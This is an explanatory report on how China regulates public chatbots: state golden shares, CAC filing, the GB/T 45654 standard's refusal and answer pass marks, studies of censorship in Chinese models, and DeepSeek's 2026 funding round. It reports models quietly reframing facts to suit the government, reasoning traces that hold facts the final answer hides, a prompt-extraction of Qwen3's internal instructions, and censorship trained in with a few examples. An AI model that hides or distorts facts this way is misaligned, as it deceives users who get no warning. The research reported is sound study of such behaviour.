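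If so, the government's main leverage was the licence. The share also gave it powers such as a vote on the editor-inchief or a view of the company's internal business. Wei concludes that firms have little choice but to sell when a state entity asks, and this is true of any firm that would lose its main product by refusing.

Meg Rithmire, a professor at Harvard Business School, thinks the state's motives vary. Sometimes it wants influence over content, sometimes it wants to finance a particular goal, and sometimes it mainly wants information. In the last case, she told The China Project, a stake "doesn't mean control. It means a seat at the table". She gives the example of stakes the state acquired after the 2015 stock market crash, when officials realised how little they understood about parts of the financial industry.

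There is little evidence that a state shareholder protects a firm from other parts of the state, though firms might also hope for this. The CAC-backed fund had held shares in Full Truck Alliance, a platform for arranging road haulage, since about 2019 or 2020, but the CAC still opened an investigation into the company in July 2021. Feng Chucheng, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, described golden shares to Reuters as a "sword of Damocles" over the firms that have them, and told Bloomberg that a state-backed investor would not be enough to overcome the regulatory obstacles to a ByteDance stock market listing.

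The firms have treated the stakes as more than a formality. Tencent lobbied over which government body would hold its shares, and the video site Bilibili pressed for a Shanghai entity. ByteDance kept the state out of its parent company, then took its own name off the Chinese subsidiary. Two people cited by The Irish Times said it wanted to distance the Chinese operations, and Wu, from its global products. That may reflect ByteDance's fear of American politicians more than anything Wu did on the board.

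## China's approval tests for chatbots

A developer has to file its model with the CAC before opening a chatbot to the public in China, whether or not the state owns shares in the company. The CAC can delay the filing until it is satisfied with the model's answers. Developers prepare by testing their models against a published standard, which sets pass marks for refusing forbidden questions and for answering permitted ones.

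### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 17 requires a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

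The measures do not define that phrase. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that it generally covers all chatbots and image generators open to the public, and possibly some products meant only for businesses. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in spring 2024.

A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has already filed only has to register the app with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the latest count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. The number of filed services had grown by two-thirds in ten months, from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry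 expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

Foreign brands go through the same system. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report of 9 November that Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, had completed filing for tablets and laptops. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

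### How a filing proceeds

On paper the procedure looks light. Article 17 refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days after launch to submit its details. According to Bit Wise, the CAC kept that step, largely a formality, and added a much harder one for generative AI that takes place before launch. The developer submits five documents:

- a report on its own security assessment
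- the service agreement
- the rules it gives to data annotators, the people who label training examples
- its list of blocked keywords
- its set of test questions

The developer also creates test accounts so that officials can question the model. If they dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Sources disagree about who does the testing. Some said the CAC's provincial offices run tests, others said these offices only forward documents to Beijing, and some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies. The officials' questions are not public, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on content control.

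Beijing's city government says filings there now take two months on average. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes the improvement to one-to-one guidance for applicants. Beijing handles about a quarter of all filings. It had completed 325 by 28 October 2026, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The average may make the process look faster than it is. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a developer cannot really fail, only adjust its model and try again, and the CAC publishes no list of firms that are still trying.

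Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, since officials had access before launch and could keep a product offline. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing better.

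### What the standard asks for

The Interim Measures contain no pass marks. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied them in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It told developers to assess themselves against these requirements and submit the results when they filed. The Standardization Administration of China then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

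Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. The groups do not receive equal attention, as the minimum numbers of keywords and test questions show:

| Group of risks | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | None | 20 | None |
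| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | None | 20 | None |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medical information | 2 | None | 20 | None |
| Minimum for the complete list | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The first group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism and pornography. Its last item is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the list can grow without anyone amending the standard.

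**Training text.** Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, the developer examines a random sample. It must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. After collection, it samples each source again under the same limit, then filters everything it has kept. Finally, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software also scans at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. A dataset built entirely from websites with 4% objectionable text would pass the 5% limit, but the developer would have to filter out about half of the objectionable text to pass the software scan.

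These limits affect the first of the five stages at which a model acquires its values. A foreign news site that often criticises the Chinese government could easily exceed the 5% limit, because harm to the national image counts as a risk. The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks. The 2025 standard drops this ban but still tells developers to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", without giving a ratio.

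**Post-training.** The standard also regulates the annotators whose work teaches a model how to answer. The developer must train and test them, and nobody may review their own annotations. A reviewer must approve every annotation meant to make answers safer, while a spot check of each batch is enough for those that teach general skills. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise based on the May 2024 draft, mentions a companion draft under which safety annotations would make up at least 30% of the total.

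**Keywords.** The developer keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly. The list has to cover only the first two groups of risks, and the minimum numbers of keywords for each risk add up to 2,500, so the developer chooses most of the entries. Developers can use keywords to filter training text and check what users type. DeepSeek's output filter relies on such a list. With weekly updates, a company can block discussion of a new scandal within days, long before it could retrain a model.

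**Test questions.** There are three sets of questions:

1. A general set of at least 2,000 covers all 31 risks. The developer draws at least 1,000 for people to grade and at least 1,000 for software to grade. In both cases, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
2. A must-refuse set of at least 500 covers the first two groups of risks. The developer draws at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
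3. A must-answer set of at least 500 covers China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The developer again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The must-answer set stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics, but it does not reward frankness. The answers should still avoid all 31 risks, and the Standardization Administration of China tells developers to bring them closer to "mainstream perception". Suppose a developer includes the question "Is China an autocracy?" in both its general and must-answer sets. A refusal would count against the model in the must-answer test, and a plain "yes" could count against it in the general test as harm to the national image. An answer about "people's democracy" would be safe in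 both.

The general test applies to the model's raw output, before any other software processes it, so an output filter cannot make a failing model pass. This pushes developers to impose political control during training, so that control is also present in any open-weight release of the same model.

All these numbers are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions, but their status has changed. In 2024 the pass marks were requirements, while the sizes of the lists were recommendations that did not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers in its main text and moves the other numbers to an appendix labelled "for reference". The whole standard is legally voluntary, as the T in its number indicates, but in practice a developer that ignored it would have trouble completing a filing.

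### Two models take the tests

Two imaginary chatbots show how the pass marks work together. Each gets 1,000 general questions, plus 300 it must refuse and 300 it must answer. For simplicity, the example assumes that people and software give the general answers the same grades.

| Test | Pass mark | Cautious model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers free of listed risks | At least 900 of 1,000 | 985 | 870 |
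| Must-refuse questions refused | At least 285 of 300 | 298 | 262 |
| Must-answer questions refused | At most 15 of 300 | 48 | 4 |

The cautious model fails because it refuses 16% of the questions it should answer, more than three times the limit. Its high marks on the other tests do not compensate, since a model has to pass every test. Its frequent refusals also help raise its marks on the general questions, because a refusal rarely contains prohibited content.

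The developer has to turn at least 33 of those 48 refusals into answers, and the fix depends on what caused them. Some may come from a keyword filter. For instance, an entry for the name of a region could block a question about its rivers, and narrowing the entry would fix that in minutes. The model will have learned the other refusals in post-training. To undo them, the developer writes examples in which an assistant answers similar questions acceptably, trains the model on those examples and reruns all the tests.

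The talkative model fails two tests, and it needs 30 more clean answers to the general questions, which no filter can supply. The developer sorts the 130 bad answers by risk, writes acceptable replies and trains the model on them. If many bad answers repeat claims from the same source, the developer may also remove that source from the training data for its next model.

The talkative model also needs 23 more refusals. The standard refers to "the model's refusal behavior" without specifying whether a refusal by separate software counts, so retraining is the safer course here too. But retraining can also make the model refuse more of the questions it must answer. It refuses four of them now and passes that test, but it will fail if it refuses another twelve.

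NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with these rules, says provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires. According to Bit Wise, NetEase advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% on the must-refuse questions, or 291 of 300, and to write 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000. A margin also reduces the risk of failing by chance. A model that would refuse exactly 95% of a very large question set falls below the pass mark of 285 in about two out of five random draws of 300 questions. At 97%, the chance is about one in fifty.

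### Text supplied by the state

Text from state media would suit a developer that has to pass these checks. It should rarely exceed the 5% limit, because editors have already removed what the party objects to. A state publisher can also sign the contract and give the assurances about source, quality and safety that the standard requires for commercial data. In Article 6 of its measures, the Chinese central government promises public training-data platforms and more "high-quality" public data, which gives the state a formal role as a supplier. The experiment by Waight and colleagues with government-scripted articles suggests that such text could strongly affect a model's answers.

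The public record of filings does not show which developers train on state media. Under Article 19, officials can require a company to explain the sources of its training data. Users have no such right, and a live app only has to display the name of its model and a filing or registration number. The 2024 document recommended that developers publish a summary of the copyright-related parts of their training data and answer outsiders' questions about it. The 2025 standard drops both recommendations.

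### What developers say about the process

Developers complain more openly about the rules on training data than about political censorship. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise translates, Alibaba asked regulators to avoid "excessive control at the input end". It accepted national security, personal information and trade secrets as red lines, and suggested dealing with the remaining risks by restricting what models say. That would make training data cheaper and easier to get without weakening the state's control over answers.

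The rules on data are also the easiest to evade. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that officials struggle to enforce the requirements to trace each source and respect copyright. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argues that companies can train on forbidden text and conceal it. The standard gives them ample opportunity to do this, because the developer writes the questions, runs the tests and grades the answers. Developers may hire an outside agency instead, but industry insiders said almost none had. The tests also don't require anyone to try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. However, officials with a test account can try this themselves, so they don't have to rely on the developer's paperwork.

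Zhipu and MiniMax, two model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had to describe such risks to investors. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* reports that Zhipu warned about the burden of at least six sets of rules, covering areas such as censorship, data security and military use. Zhipu also stated that its main products had required no regulatory approval. It could still have faced a demanding filing process, because Chinese law does not formally treat a filing as an approval.

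MiniMax warned that users might generate illegal, obscene or "incendiary" content, and that authorities might then require it to restrict or discontinue features or whole products. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how often officials intervene. They do show that MiniMax considered losing a product a risk worth disclosing. The warnings don't describe any change that officials demanded in a model's answers.

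### Is enforcement strict or pragmatic?

China's labelling standard for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Tech Jack Solutions lists it as the only mandatory one among four new standards for generative AI. A revised Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. In April, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the CAC and four other departments issued rules for services that imitate a human companion, and the rules took effect in July. One such service had completed filing by the end of October.

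The largest reported enforcement campaign was also in 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, gives the CAC's results for the first phase: action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of over six million items of illegal information. These figures are weak evidence about political control of the main chatbots. Even in October, only 2,200 services and apps had been filed or registered, so most of the 14,000 products must have been outside the system. Some may have launched without filing.

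In January 2026, an appeal court heard what Merits & Tree calls the first Chinese case in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over pornographic content. For ordinary breaches, the Interim Measures apply the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

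Some evidence suggests that enforcement is pragmatic. Article 3 of the measures calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and in August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, said the agency would streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. Beijing's shorter waiting times suggest that at least one local office has acted on this. Regulators have also dropped requirements that could have slowed the industry. The TC260 document required anyone building on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to use one that the authorities had on file. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The national standard omits this requirement. The standard's translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, say it is unclear how far officials can enforce its tougher measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their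 models so often.

The argument that the approval process is strict rests mostly on what happens before launch. Officials test the model, ask for higher scores than the standard requires and can prolong the process indefinitely. Lawyers told Bit Wise that contact with the CAC appeared to continue after launch, as it does for social media platforms.

Both descriptions can be true, because regulators have been flexible about paperwork, waiting times and the choice of foundation model but have not relaxed the political tests. The 2024 document included a request that developers watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons. The 2025 standard omits that passage but keeps all eight risks under core socialist values, with the same minimum numbers of keywords and questions.

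## What Chinese models refuse and where the refusal is built in

China's approval tests require a chatbot to refuse some political questions and give acceptable answers to others. Researchers therefore measure both refusals and slanted answers, which omit, deny or replace facts in a way that suits the government. A developer can reduce refusals by teaching a model to give slanted answers instead, so a model that refuses less often is not necessarily more candid.

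In an early ranking from 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave ByteDance's chatbot a "compliance" score of 66.4% and a GPT-4 model from OpenAI 7.1%. Such a score is the share of a model's answers that satisfy a set of content rules. If the rules include core socialist values, a model passes by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and fails by describing them accurately. A low score means that a model's answers often depart from Chinese rules, but does not necessarily mean that they are inaccurate or dangerous.

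### How often models refuse or follow the party line

Pan and Xu have some of the most reliable figures on refusal, because they put their 145 questions to most models in 100 separate conversations. They counted a short answer containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early model from Zhipu, 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

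Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. But models that refuse more often do not always make more errors. Baichuan's model refused most often, yet it missed the key facts entirely only about 8% of the time. Three of the four Chinese models in the study date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year.

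The US government has tested newer models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI asks a model political questions and measures how many of the Communist Party's talking points it agrees with. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. The rates are less dramatic than that ratio, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

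NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, gave the Moonshot model a censorship score of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and found very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had since expanded its question set, so the 26% cannot be compared with V3.1's 12%.

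CAISI is not a disinterested judge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI may also have stopped publishing this kind of result. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation. NIST lists five domains for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, including cyber and mathematics, and none is political.

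In July 2026, independent researchers Quelle, Bright and colleagues asked 19 current models to write social media posts in English supporting various claims (*InfoOps Bench*, 2026). Fifty claims were uncontroversial, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Another 50 were well founded but critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They worded each request in four ways and used another AI model to judge whether the post kept the claim intact.

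| Model | Uncontroversial claims supported | China-critical claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 18 points suggests that some of the effect is ordinary caution about contentious claims. Such caution cannot explain the drops of 55 to 78 points in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Zhipu's model behaved much like a Western one, at least in English.

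CEIAS found party language even in answers about other countries. In April 2026 it put 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, to Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The topic mattered more than the country, as questions about food or geography usually got a normal answer, while questions about human rights or political opposition often did not.

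On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced much of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin ones. Political content intruded on 81% of answers about Taiwan. Even Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwanese cuisine described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China". CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used Anthropic's Claude to score the replies, so small differences between models mean little.

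### Which requests set off a refusal

Liu and colleagues varied both the political direction of requests and their potential to bring people together. In the Chinese models they tested, the potential for collective action affected refusals more than whether a request criticised or supported the government. The models refused more often when a request would help to mobilise people, even for a peaceful event in support of the government.

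This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. But the models are less selective and also refuse some criticism that involves no organising. Liu and colleagues caution that the average gap in political refusals between Chinese and American models depends on which models are compared.

Some refusals look accidental. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have triggered the refusal.

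### From refusal to slant in image models

A user can also upload a photograph and ask what it shows. For *The party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tested Chinese models with text and with 200 images likely to trigger censorship. It concluded that several layers of these systems censor images.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. The prompts were in Chinese and English and used 200 images, including 45 of politically related subjects that China permits. Two AI judges scored refusal separately from what the study calls state-aligned framing, meaning a description that advances the government's account. Three human experts checked a sample of 200 answers, and the judges agreed with the human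 majority about 89% of the time.

Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing. The Chinese models also used it more than the two foreign ones, by a factor of 1.6 or 3.2 depending on the judge. Refusals fell over four generations of Qwen, while state-aligned framing rose. An answer that calls the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks "a military parade" contains no refusal, so a test that counts apologies would miss it, and the user gets no warning that anything is missing.

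The Qwen result comes from one company, and the four models differ in size and partly in design, so the trend may not be due to a change in censorship policy. The trend does fit the incentives that the approval tests create.

### Telling a trained refusal from a filter

The most direct test of whether refusal is built into an open-weight model is to run it without its maker's filter, as Naseh and colleagues did with R1. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not classify as harmful. Because they chose only prompts that R1 censored, they could not use the collection to measure how often R1 censors in general. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics.

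The original collection is more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of those prompts when the researchers ran it on Microsoft's cloud. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored no more than 0.3%. DeepSeek therefore probably added much of the censorship during R1's post-training.

Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model censored its responses to 82% of a separate set of Taiwan questions, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. It also began to censor other topics related to China, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. A developer could therefore build in strong political censorship with very few examples, and it could extend to subjects that nobody had listed.

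In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined the software around the models. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to the chatbots of Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated the test five times, and recorded the data passing between each service and the user's browser.

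When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's service sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content because separate software had withdrawn the model's answer. Other blocks came at the first stage, before the model wrote anything, or after it had searched the web. Four of the services blocked the same questions at the first stage in all five tests, as a fixed keyword list would. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Only 29 of the 349 queries blocked at that stage were blocked there every time, because a model words its answer differently on each attempt.

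Error messages can also help distinguish a service's filter from the model's own behavior. Quelle and colleagues found that Moonshot's own service rejected 55 of their 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could respond. Kimi supported the claim in about a third of the roughly 145 prompts that got through, compared with 88% for uncontroversial claims. Most of the gap would therefore remain without this filter, unless Moonshot also runs another filter that returns no error.

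Comparing a model's refusals across languages is easy, but the results are harder to interpret. Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Trained refusals could weaken in languages that featured less in post-training, but a filter can also vary by language. Ablove and colleagues report that the filters of DeepSeek, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao rejected the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, and a largely different set in English.

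*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, in a test with over 100 prompts, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CEIAS found a large difference between languages for DeepSeek but none for Qwen. It used OpenRouter, which passes questions to models hosted by various companies. Some of these companies may add their own instructions, so the results cannot show where the difference comes from.

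On the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave either a stock statement favourable to China (97.3% of cases) or an outright refusal. By contrast, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning included sensitive facts that its final answer omitted or reworded. The mismatch was greatest for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to mobilise.

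When a model's reasoning contains information that its final answer omits, training is the more likely cause, although a system prompt could have a similar effect. The reasoning shows that the model had the information, and a filter that only deletes whole answers would not produce a fluent new version.

CEIAS also describes a China Media Project investigation that elicited what appeared to be Qwen3's internal instructions. They included "Keep the answer positive and constructive" for questions about China, but called for neutrality on Belgium or Kenya. This is weaker evidence than a mismatch between reasoning and answer, because a model can invent plausible instructions when asked for them.

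Censorship trained into a Chinese model does not always carry over to models that others build from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, trained on the first one's output, answered that evidence showed the camps existed. Yet *Guided Intelligence*, by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. The method may partly explain the difference. A developer who trains a new model on another's answers can choose which answers to copy, while one who modifies a downloaded model starts with everything its maker trained into it.

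### Does refusal vary with ownership?

If state shareholders made chatbots stricter, those from ByteDance and Alibaba should be unusually strict because of the firms' golden shares. The table lists those shares alongside the two sets of results that cover the most firms. Ablove and colleagues counted blocked queries. CEIAS took answers on its ten most sensitive topics and counted those in which China displaced much of the content.

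| Company | Golden share in a group company by March 2025 | Queries blocked by the service, out of 240 | Answers displaced by China, English / Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | None reported | 186 | Not tested |
| Moonshot | None reported | 117 | 41% / 83% |
| DeepSeek | None reported | 88 | 35% / 75% |
| Alibaba | Yes, since 2023 | 62 | About 14% in both |
| ByteDance | Yes, since 2021 | 14 | Not tested |
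| Zhipu | None reported | Not tested | 8% / 62% |

The two services with a golden share somewhere in the group blocked 16% of queries, less than the 54% blocked by the other three. This pattern is weak, because even if the shares had no effect, the two firms that have them would come out lowest among the five about one time in ten. Qwen also isn't lenient on every topic. It failed on 97.5% of CEIAS's questions about Taiwan, the worst result of the four models.

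Ablove and colleagues measured blocking by software outside the model, so the table also doesn't show that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, is the most open. A chatbot whose own answers already satisfy the rules would rarely trigger that blocking. Doubao's high compliance score from Fudan is consistent with this explanation, and so is its choice of sources, since 22% of its search results came from ByteDance's own censored news app, Toutiao.

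Golden shares are only one form of state ownership. Zhipu, for example, raised money from a Hangzhou city fund in March 2025, but its models are still among the least restrictive in English. Tencent is missing from the table because the available results combine its chatbot with others. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao on ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media. Together, the five chatbots repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, and NewsGuard found the problem in all five.

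DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence that a developer can build a heavily censored model without a state shareholder. It released R1 and R1-0528 before a state fund invested in the company, and R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model in CAISI's tests.

### The same law and much of the same text

All these firms face the same law and approval tests, whoever owns their shares, which is a simpler explanation for what they have in common. The law lets developers choose their method, which may explain why one firm relies on a filter and another on training. Differences between local regulators are a less convincing explanation, because Baidu, Moonshot and ByteDance are all based in Beijing, yet their services blocked 186, 117 and 14 queries respectively.

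The law may also help explain why some models are much more candid in English. The 2023 rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a developer selling to foreign customers has a commercial reason to focus its political training on Chinese. GLM-5's jump from 8% to 62% between the two languages could result from such a policy or from a difference in training text.

Censored training text affects a model's output even if nobody adds a political rule. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared simple language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with the same software trained on Chinese Wikipedia. One test headline quoted Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and the Wikipedia version classed the headline as positive, but the Baidu version classed it as negative.

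In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for the same effect in modern models. They built a classifier that told censored from uncensored Chinese writing with 91% accuracy, and used it to test the models. They found signs of censorship bias in every model they evaluated, including Western ones.

Shared training text explains slant better than it explains refusal. A model trained on little text about a protest may give a poor or false account of it, but that gap does not obviously explain why the model would apologise and change the subject. A lack of information also cannot explain R1's empty reasoning or why Qwen's service sends an answer and then withdraws it.

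## DeepSeek and its state shareholder

DeepSeek had no known state shareholder until June 2026, when it raised outside money for the first time and a national investment fund bought about 0.28% of the company. Researchers had already been testing its models for well over a year, so DeepSeek is a rare case in which a developer's models can be compared before and after the state bought shares.

### The June 2026 round

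Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Before letting in other investors, he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% in April 2026 by contributing 5 million yuan of new capital, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*. Including shares held through other entities, he owned 84.3%. The direct stake matters because a Chinese company needs two-thirds of the votes to change its charter, merge or dissolve. A shareholder with more than a third can therefore block any of these, as DIGITIMES explains.

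The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), Liang committed 20 billion yuan, the internet group Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion. This state fund dates from January 2025 and has registered capital of 60 billion yuan, according to the investment database Fundable.

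In May, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) wrongly named a different and better-known state investor, the "Big Fund" that finances China's chipmakers, as the leader of the round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang himself was the largest backer.

The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that investors had to put their money into a limited partnership instead of DeepSeek itself. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

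Tencent and the others are limited partners in Hangzhou Chengli, which means they contribute money and share the profits while a managing partner makes the decisions. DeepSeek's shareholder register lists Chengli, not Tencent, and Chengli's votes are controlled by its managing partner, a company 99% owned by Liang.

DeepSeek has never publicly detailed the round, and none of these accounts quotes the fund. The evidence for each part of the deal varies:

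| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The fund directly owns about 0.28% | Company registry |
| Outside investors hold 8.52% through Chengli | Company registry |
| DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan | Calculated from an investor's stock exchange filing |
| The fund paid 1 billion yuan | Press reports, consistent with the registry |
| The fund can vote and is free to sell | Unnamed sources |
| The other investors cannot sell for five years | Unnamed sources |

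The registry figures come from 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The valuation comes from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that held a small indirect stake. Reuters reported in July that Korrun had disclosed the price paid by a fund it had invested in, which was 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. At that price, 1 billion yuan would buy 0.285%, very close to the registered stake.

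The fund's right to vote is also plausible, because a direct shareholder in a Chinese company normally votes in proportion to its holding. Bloomberg's sources gave the same account, according to a summary in Techmeme's *Sources*. Liang's contribution is harder to confirm. All the new capital recorded in July was registered in the names of Chengli and the state fund. Their combined 8.8% was worth about 31 billion yuan, which roughly matches what the outside investors paid but does not account for Liang's 20 billion yuan.

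### What a vote of 0.28% can do

If the fund proposed that DeepSeek's models refuse more political questions and Liang opposed it, the proposal would lose by about 99.7% to 0.3%, because he controls nearly all the other votes. The fund would need roughly 120 times its June holding to block even a change to the charter. It also could not call an extraordinary shareholders' meeting alone, because that takes a tenth of the votes. Most decisions about a model's answers would never reach such a meeting.

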